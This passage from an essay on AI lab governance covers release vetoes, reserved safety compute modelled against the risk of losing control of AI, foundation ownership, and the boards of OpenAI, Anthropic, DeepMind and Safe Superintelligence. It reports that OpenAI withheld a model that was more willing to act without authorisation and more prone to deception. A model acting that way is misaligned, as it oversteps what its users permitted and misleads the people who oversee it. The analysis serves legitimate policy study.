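Barkett and colleagues recommend something similar for AI labs. They want safety staff to be able to impose delays that the managers trying to release a model can't overrule. They also want objections to get a written answer and reach someone outside that chain of command. But they doubt new rules alone will be enough, because people can drift while following every rule.

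Organisations with both a social and a commercial aim have a similar difficulty, since each aim tends to attract different people. In 2010 Julie Battilana and Silvia Dorado compared two pioneering microfinance lenders in Bolivia, which made small loans to people whom ordinary banks would not serve. BancoSol hired some people with experience in banking and others with experience in social work. The two groups disagreed about how to run the business, and the conflict became serious enough to harm it. Caja Los Andes mostly hired people with little work experience and trained them in its own way of lending. These employees came to see themselves as good microfinance loan officers rather than as bankers or social workers, and the company had much less conflict.

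This comparison covers only two companies, and Los Andes opened three years after its rival, so it could learn from the rival's troubles. A lab would also struggle to copy Los Andes' hiring, because safety research often needs people with years of specialised training. But a lab could train product engineers and safety researchers together in how to test a model, so that both groups regard testing as part of doing the job well.

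Separate roles can also work if the people in them have to talk to each other. In 2015 Battilana and colleagues studied French businesses that employ long-term unemployed people. These businesses can do well by giving social and commercial work to different staff, provided the two groups meet regularly to settle their disagreements. A safety team could meet product managers in the same way while keeping its own budget and its power to stop a release.

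In Stanford Social Innovation Review, Battilana, Anne-Claire Pache and Chloe Lemmel-Hay extend the argument to boards. They recommend choosing directors with both kinds of experience, but warn that such boards often split into factions, citing OpenAI's board in 2023 as an example. At IDEES, a French company that finds temporary work for people who struggle to get jobs, the board's chairman met with directors between board meetings and explained each side's views to the other. The article describes boards that managed well but doesn't compare them with boards that used the same methods and failed, and IDEES never had to decide whether to withhold a product worth billions of dollars.

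Hiring and meetings have limited effect when owners want something else. Compartamos, a Mexican microfinance lender, began as a charity, became a bank and sold shares to the public in 2007. Its early investors made very large profits, while its borrowers were paying more than 80% a year in interest. Defenders replied that the profits had paid for loans to many more poor people. Even carefully chosen and trained loan officers could not have settled that argument.

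### Who can stop a release at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is the closest thing the company has to the Navy's safety office. It is a board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI made the committee independent, it named as the other members Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. None of them manages an OpenAI product.

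A Fortune (2025) interview with Kolter described the four-person committee as able to halt a release it finds unsafe. OpenAI makes the slightly weaker claim that the committee, "along with the full board", oversees launches and can delay one until safety concerns are addressed. It is unclear what would happen if the committee wanted a delay and the other directors did not.

The committee also learns about a model's test results from the company's leaders, who brief it before major releases. The Navy's safety office, by contrast, can send its own auditors to a shipyard. The committee's four part-time directors would need expert staff to do anything comparable, as *Who Is Zico Kolter* points out. It also reports that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever blocked a release.

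OpenAI has held back at least one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026 it announced that it would not release the model as planned, after its own researchers raised concerns. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which customers would like, but also more willing to act without authorisation. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, adds that it was more prone to deception than earlier models and that OpenAI had meant to release it in October. Beaumont called the decision a delay, but Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that OpenAI would not release the model at all.

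This is good evidence that safety staff inside a research organisation can influence a release, as Chen hoped when he moved them there. It is weaker evidence of the committee's influence, because the public accounts do not say who made the decision. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the choice but objected to a private company making it.

Anthropic gives this kind of responsibility to its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees its safety framework and shares the final decision on risk assessments with the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. A founder is harder to ignore than an ordinary manager, but his appointment gave one person the jobs of leading research and judging whether its results are safe, which the Navy gives to different people.

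| Body | Who chooses its members | Who can overrule it | Has it stopped a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The board | Possibly the full board | Its chairman will not say |
| OpenAI's safety systems staff | Managers | Managers and the board | Their concerns preceded the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | The company | Unclear, since the officer decides jointly with the chief executive | No publicly known case |

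Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but it has not said publicly whether the officer insisted on this or agreed to it. A veto that nobody has visibly used is hard to judge, because managers may be withdrawing risky models before anyone has to refuse them, or the person with the veto may be approving everything.

### Dividing compute in advance

A safety team can have the power to stop a release but lack the compute to test whether it should. OpenAI's Superalignment team did not get the 20% of compute it was promised, partly because managers reconsidered the allocation every quarter. The Columbia accident board recommended funding safety from a budget that the shuttle programme did not control. The equivalent for a lab would be a fixed share of compute reserved for safety.

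In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models what such a share might achieve. In the model, a regulator divides one lab's compute among customers, capability research (which makes models stronger) and safety research. The regulator wants to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI, but it can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and can't delay any level of capability by more than 12 months.

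The model covers a dangerous period that begins when AI can fully automate programming and ends when it beats top experts at virtually everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. Capability research gets 50% of the compute, customers get 45% and safety gets 5%, and total compute doubles every six months. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

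At any moment, the monthly danger is (*h* + *kv*)e^(−*S*), where *h* is the danger of spending a month with models as capable as the current ones, *v* is the speed of progress, *k* is the extra danger from each unit of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to *S* halves all future danger. Half of normal safety learning happens without dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Raising that share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

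In the main comparison, customers can lose 11.5% of the service they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. Capability research keeps its 50% share throughout, so every extra chip for safety is taken from serving customers.

| How the regulator divides the compute | Safety's share | Customers' share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 45% | 75% |
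| Constant shares | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| One change, 30% of the way through | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Up to eleven changes | Over a third, falling to 5% by halfway | The rest | 51.0% |

Spending early works better because what the lab learns in the first month reduces the danger in every later month. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has fewer chips and weaker models at the start.

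Gan also tried a starting risk of 25%, which the last method reduces to 14%. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), where *H* is the danger added up over the whole period. The method cuts *H* by a little under half in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is far too pessimistic can therefore still accept that safety compute might halve the danger, if they agree with the assumptions about how safety research works.

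A lab or regulator would have to choose the shares before knowing how productive safety research will be. Gan tested constant shares in 13 versions of the model with different assumptions about that productivity. In the ten where safety work does not also make models more capable, choosing without this knowledge added at most 0.28 percentage points to the risk. In the other three, it could add much more, up to 5.9 points in one of the main cases. These figures compare constant shares only with each other, so they do not mean that constant shares are close to the best choice. Moving safety compute to the start lowers the risk by a further 6.7 points.

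The result suggests that a simple promise could work, because a lab would not need to know which research will succeed before reserving compute for it. But the lab in this model has no aims of its own and does what the regulator tells it, while OpenAI's managers had other uses for the chips. The model also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version where the danger continues, constant shares chosen in advance leave a 99% chance of catastrophe.

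AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that US law require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Customers would gain, and nearly all the cuts would come from capability research. By Gan's equations, cutting research from 50% to 5% would stretch the 18 months to about 33, which is longer than his regulator allows. The AI Futures Project expects some safety work to improve capabilities too, by as much as spending another 5% on research would, which would shorten the period to about 28 months.

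Gan's model and the AI Futures Project differ on when extra time is most valuable. The AI Futures Project thinks constant shares slow progress too much at the beginning, when models are weaker, and too little near the end, when there is more danger and researchers could use very capable AIs to help with safety. In Gan's main version, a month of safety work is equally productive throughout. His advice to spend early holds unless better models make that work more than three times as productive by the end. Nobody knows whether they will, but it seems plausible for AI that beats top experts.

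The Institute for Progress, a think tank, suggests waiting until automated research passes a defined threshold of risk and then moving compute from the dangerous work to customers or safety, instead of reserving constant shares. A lab would give up less before the threshold, but the plan would work only if people recognised the threshold in time and acted when the sacrifice was greatest.

Competitors weaken any of these plans. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, adds a foreign rival that does not follow the rules. If the leading lab uses 5% of its compute for capability research and 25% for safety, the chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is still 41%, and about three-quarters of that risk comes from the rival.

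Gan also asks whether customers or capability research should give up the compute. Under his main assumptions, a lab loses less by taking it from research once research uses more than about 64% of the lab's chips. Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026 show that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though this includes free users and the company's own use of its models. He concludes that Anthropic should free up compute for extra safety work by slowing its capability research, because its customers already want more compute than they can get.

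Someone would also have to check that a lab was not relabelling capability research as safety research to meet its minimum share. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish nearly everything they produce with the reserved compute. A company that used it for capability research would be paying for work that its competitors could copy. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, which would do little harm even if companies wasted it, and raise the minimum once the rules worked. It admits that researchers might avoid their most useful experiments if publishing them would reveal how the company builds its best models.

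In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for internal safety teams, independent auditors and a board committee to oversee the results, but does not reserve any compute for safety. Anthropic has estimated that safety work received about 6% of its research compute, but that figure covers a single week and relies on staff labelling their own work as best they could. The company plans its compute as one pool and does not assess it by workload, so it would have to start keeping those records before an auditor could check a promised share.

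## Ownership and boards designed to outrank profit

Managers can cancel a reserved compute budget, and directors can replace a safety officer whose objections cost the company too much money. Safeguards inside a lab therefore depend on who chooses its directors. Some founders have tried to protect their company's purpose from the start by giving control to people who can't profit from abandoning it. Whether that works depends on who appoints those people, who can sue if they neglect the purpose, and who can rewrite the rules.

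### Companies owned by foundations

Foundations in northern Europe have controlled large businesses for well over a century. The Danish brewer J. C. Jacobsen set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 and left it his brewery. In 1889 the physicist Ernst Abbe created a foundation that soon owned the German optics company Carl Zeiss. Abbe's rules gave the workers pensions and paid holidays, and capped top managers' pay at ten times an average worker's. The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds about 28% of the drugmaker's shares but about 77% of the votes.

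A foundation has no shareholders, so nobody can make a fortune by persuading it to sell. *Enterprise Foundations*, by Thomsen and Kavadis, lists Bosch, Rolex, Ikea and Tata among the other large companies that foundations ultimately own.

Denmark has enough foundation-controlled companies for statistical studies. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other companies over the period 2003 to 2012.

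| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, failed or merged | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Share of assets paid for with owners' money instead of debt | 52% | 42% |
| Variation in the largest owner's stake (standard deviation, in percentage points) | 11.6 | 15.0 |
| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The foundation-owned companies were also much bigger, averaging 817 employees compared with 38, and big companies may close less often whoever owns them. The advantages remained when Thomsen and colleagues compared only large companies. The results were less clear in the comparison with family-owned companies. The test of closures found no reliable difference, although separate estimates showed better survival for the foundation-owned companies.

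Earlier studies generally found that foundation-owned companies' profits and stock returns were no worse than other companies', and sometimes slightly better. Economists had expected them to do badly, because no owner gets richer by watching the managers closely.

This evidence measures how long companies last and how patiently they invest, not whether they keep to a purpose that costs them money. Thomsen and colleagues define an industrial foundation as one whose most important goal is to preserve a business. They left out charitable foundations for which business came second, which are the owners most like those AI labs have tried to create. Founders also tend to give foundations companies that have already succeeded, which could explain some of the survival advantage. The Carlsberg Foundation, itself a company owner, funds the research project on foundation ownership described in its *Long-Term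 Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*.

Novo Nordisk's foundation used its power in 2025 to demand better business results. The company's diabetes and weight-loss drugs had been very successful, but an American competitor was taking sales from them. The foundation wanted a faster overhaul than the board did. In October the chairman and six other independent directors announced they would leave, and the foundation's chairman took over as chairman of the company. The foundation acted within its purpose, which includes giving the company a stable basis. But the episode shows that an owner without a profit motive can still push a company hard to sell more.

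A need for capital can change a company's ownership rules, as it did at Carlsberg. Its foundation once had to own at least 51% of the company's shares. In 2007 the foundation lowered the minimum to 25%, as long as it kept a majority of the votes, and the next year Carlsberg issued new shares to help pay for its part of the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle. Thomsen and colleagues warn that foundation-owned companies may have trouble raising money because they don't want to dilute the foundation's stake. A brewery can usually grow at the pace its profits allow, but a frontier lab that does so may fall behind within a year.

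### Ben & Jerry's and its independent board

Ben & Jerry's, an American ice-cream maker known for its political campaigns, tried to keep its purpose after Unilever bought it in 2000 for $326 million. The merger agreement created an independent board that fills most of its own seats and is responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. Unilever controlled the finances and operations, and chose the chief executive after consulting the board.

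In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. The next year Unilever sold the brand's Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling there. Ben & Jerry's board sued, a judge refused to block the sale, and the two sides settled in December 2022. The board sued again in 2024, accusing Unilever of silencing its statements about Gaza, and later of removing the chief executive because of the brand's activism. Unilever rejected the accusations. Co-founder Jerry Greenfield resigned in September 2025, saying that the company had lost its independence.

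Unilever spun off its ice-cream business that December as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent limited directors to nine years, so the board's chair and two other members lost their seats. Magnum presented the limit as good governance, and such limits are common. Critics, including the other founder, Ben Cohen, saw it as an attempt to end the board's independence.

The independent board lasted 25 years and gave Ben & Jerry's a way to take its owner to court. But Unilever owned the assets and could act first, so the board had to ask a judge to undo decisions that had already taken effect. A safety board at an AI lab would have the same problem if it could only sue after a release, because a lab can't easily undo what people have done with a model.

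### OpenAI's nonprofit and the company it controls

Unlike the board of Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI's nonprofit started as the parent. When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, the nonprofit's directors, who chose their own successors, controlled it. Only a minority of them could hold a financial stake. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. If a $10 million investment would otherwise have paid $3 billion, the investor would receive $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion.

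These rules let the directors dismiss Altman in November 2023, but staff and Microsoft forced them to reverse the decision within days. Investors challenged the rules next, and in December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware could go to court to protect the nonprofit's charitable purpose, so OpenAI needed them not to oppose its restructuring plan. After talks with both, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. The restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, removed the profit cap. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company and a right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. According to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued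 OpenAI and lost*, Microsoft has 27%, and employees and other investors have the remaining 47%.

The attorneys general required directors to consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. They also set conditions on who controls the board. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The chair of the foundation's safety committee may attend the company's board meetings but may not serve on its board. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general before it makes important changes to its governance.

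The weak point of this structure is the foundation's lack of independence from the company. When the restructuring took effect, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, so they were supervising themselves. OpenAI agreed that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not serve on both boards, but directors who do could still hold a large majority. The University of Western Australia article accepts that the foundation has formal control but describes OpenAI as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

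The attorneys general did obtain something that OpenAI's directors had been ready to give up. In an earlier case, in 2002, the charitable trust that controls the chocolate maker Hershey called off a sale of the company after Pennsylvania's attorney general went to court. But nobody can force an attorney general to act, and a small state office may struggle to judge whether a new AI model is safe.

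### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Elon Musk, who donated $38 million to OpenAI in its first years, sued to enforce its founding purpose. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and Brockman of turning it into a moneymaking business behind his back. His main claims were breach of charitable trust, meaning the misuse of assets given for a charitable purpose, and unjust enrichment.

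After three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to reject Musk's suit on 18 May 2026 because he had filed it too late. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explains that the verdict was only advisory, and that the jury did not have to decide whether Microsoft had helped with any breach. The jury also never considered OpenAI's defence that Musk had himself acted improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival business. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict and dismissed both claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, but Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested an appeal could be difficult.

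No court therefore decided whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise, or what a charity must do to keep such a promise while raising billions of dollars. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) notes that the jury did not get past the first question on its form.

The deadline matters a great deal for organisations that change gradually. Musk filed the federal case in August 2024, and Fortune reports a three-year time limit, so the cut-off was August 2021. By then OpenAI had its capped-profit company and Microsoft's first $1 billion, but ChatGPT was more than a year away. A donor who waited to see whether the new structure would change OpenAI's behaviour would have waited too long. The verdict depended on what Musk knew and when, so another donor might have a different deadline. But anyone who wants to enforce a lab's mission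 in court has reason to sue at the first worrying change, even though the evidence of harm is weakest then.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's founders made the company a public benefit corporation, then gave a separate trust the power to protect its purpose. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the corporate form was not enough because it does not make directors accountable to the public.

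Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit with the public interest. They need 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth if the company is on a stock exchange. At the offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. Many investment funds could meet this requirement, but a person harmed by a model could not sue on these grounds without buying the shares. The law also protects directors who make an informed decision and have no personal interest in the result.

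The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats, one of them vacant. Its members choose their own successors. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that they serve one-year terms, renewable without limit. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Shareholders with ordinary voting rights elect the other three, but a special share gives the seven founders a majority of those votes.

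| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company belonging to the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The trust | Elects four of seven directors | No |
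| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the founders' special share was meant to protect them from outside shareholders' pressure. Selling more shares to the public does not reduce the founders' 50.1%. If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the special share's votes are divided in the same proportions as Class A shareholders' votes. The special share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

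Lichtenberg also reports that each founder has about 240 million ordinary shares. Together, the founders' shares make up roughly a tenth of the company. If the founders keep their pledges to give away 80%, they will have about 2% of the profits and still control the general vote. They would gain less from a high share price, which might make it easier for them to hold back a model. But ordinary shareholders also could not remove them if they neglected safety.

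The trust's power also has limits. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter's account of the prospectus, the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and choose directors but can't stop a release themselves. Mowshowitz considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its current members are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. They may choose excellent directors, but they would probably need help to judge a disputed test for hidden goals.

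It is less clear who could make the trustees do their job, because the parties that can enforce the trust are the ones the trustees may need to resist. The lawyers who designed the trust described its legal form in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique from before the share sale, quotes their explanation that the company can enforce the trust, as can shareholders who have held enough shares for long enough.

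The same critique quotes the lawyers as saying that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. Their concern was reasonable, since trustees who appoint their own successors could make terrible decisions with nobody to correct them. But a trust that shareholders can change offers less protection when the pressure comes from them.

Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the shares planned for Anthropic's employees as tie-breaking votes on some issues. On Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. OpenAI's staff overruled their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. Anthropic's staff could take part in a similar decision through a formal vote, which would be less chaotic but would still give a say to people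 whose savings depend on the company's share price.

The trust gained the right to elect a majority of directors only in February 2026, the same month Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause. If the trustees had disagreed with that decision, their main remedy would have been to replace directors, a slow and drastic response to one policy change. The trustees and the founders have not yet had a public dispute that showed which of them would win.

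### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind's founders sought similar protection after selling the company. Google bought the London lab in 2014 for a reported £400 million, after agreeing to set up an ethics board and keep DeepMind's technology out of military use. The founders then spent years asking for more independence and a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI.

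Google refused, and DeepMind's leaders told their staff in 2021 that the talks were over. Google appointed DeepMind's directors and could change its rules, and no outside trustee or donor could take the dispute to court. Google had also paid for years of DeepMind's losses, and its parent company wrote off £1.1 billion of the lab's debt, according to DeepMind's 2019 accounts. An independent DeepMind would have needed another source of money and computing power on that scale, and it had no popular product of its own to provide them.

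In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. The new Google DeepMind became responsible for the models behind Google's chatbot. In February 2025 Google also dropped its published promise not to develop AI for weapons. We can't know whether an independent DeepMind would have done better. It might have run out of money, or started selling a chatbot to survive.

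### Safe Superintelligence and its plan to avoid products

Ilya Sutskever took a different approach when he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy in June 2024, after leaving OpenAI. The company planned to build only a safe AI system far more capable than people, and to sell nothing before it was finished. Until then, it would have no customers to satisfy and no popular product competing with research for chips.

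The company still needed money from investors, who put in $1 billion in 2024 and about $2 billion more in 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion. Meta tried to buy it and, after Sutskever refused, hired the company's chief executive, Gross. Sutskever replaced him in July 2025.

Sutskever defended the strategy in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He argued that larger labs use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the gap in research budgets is smaller than the gap in total spending. But he said the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change, because the work could take a long time and he had come to see more value in letting people experience powerful AI before it becomes superintelligent.

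His second reason is a respectable argument for releasing products, close to the one OpenAI has long used. It also shows that the company's protection is mainly a business plan rather than a set of formal rules, and its leaders can change that plan whenever they find a good reason. Investors who bought in at a $32 billion valuation will eventually want a return.

### Whether formal control survives when people and money can leave

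The strongest objection to all these designs is that a board can have full legal authority over a company that has lost what it needs to operate. The table lists the formal powers.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who can sue over the purpose | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's | The independent board, for most of its own seats | The independent board, under the merger agreement | Both sides, but Magnum brought in term limits |
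| OpenAI | The foundation | Attorneys general, perhaps donors, and shareholders with 2% | The foundation and the company, after notifying the attorneys general |
| Anthropic | The trust for four seats, the founders in practice for three | Shareholders with 2% or $2 million of shares, and some long-standing shareholders for the trust | Founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |
| DeepMind | Google | No independent body | Google |
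| Safe Superintelligence | Its founders and investors, as far as is known | Shareholders, as at other companies | Its founders and investors |

If Anthropic's trust removed a popular chief executive, it would face the same danger that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023, because a different share structure can't stop researchers from resigning. DeepMind's founders and staff agreed with Google about much of the work, but the lab depended on Google's money and chips.

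Anthropic is better protected against a sudden loss of capital. It expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sale and the private sale to business partners, according to Zinner, while about $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year after September 2026. Google and AMD also paid $12.5 billion for shares, which counted towards money they had agreed to provide under certain conditions, so Anthropic now has that cash whether or not it meets them.

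Anthropic's longer commitments are much larger. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports $417 billion of future computing and infrastructure leases in the October filing. Zinner puts the company's total commitments at roughly $900 billion. The suppliers' contracts also determine what happens if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent.

Defenders of these designs can fairly answer that nobody has tried them for long. Anthropic's trust has been able to elect a board majority for about ten months, and the founders' special share is only a few weeks old. OpenAI's restructured foundation has existed for just over a year. Zeiss and Carlsberg had decades to correct their rules, and early failures did not prove that foundation ownership was a bad idea.

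OpenAI's nonprofit failed to make Altman's dismissal last, but its legal status gave two attorneys general a reason to intervene a year later. Without that status, OpenAI could probably have completed its original plan, under which investors would have controlled the company. The formal rules had some effect when someone outside the company was able and willing to enforce them.

The foundation-owned companies had two advantages that time alone will not give an AI lab. First, most could fund their growth from profits, so they seldom needed investors who might demand control. A successful product could give a lab the same freedom, and Anthropic's revenue may already be starting to do so. Second, the companies' sales supported their foundations' purposes. Carlsberg's foundation could support science by selling more beer, and Abbe's workers got their pensions because Zeiss sold good lenses. But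 a lab's purpose may sometimes require it to withhold the product that pays for everything else, and the Danish studies did not test whether a foundation would make that choice.
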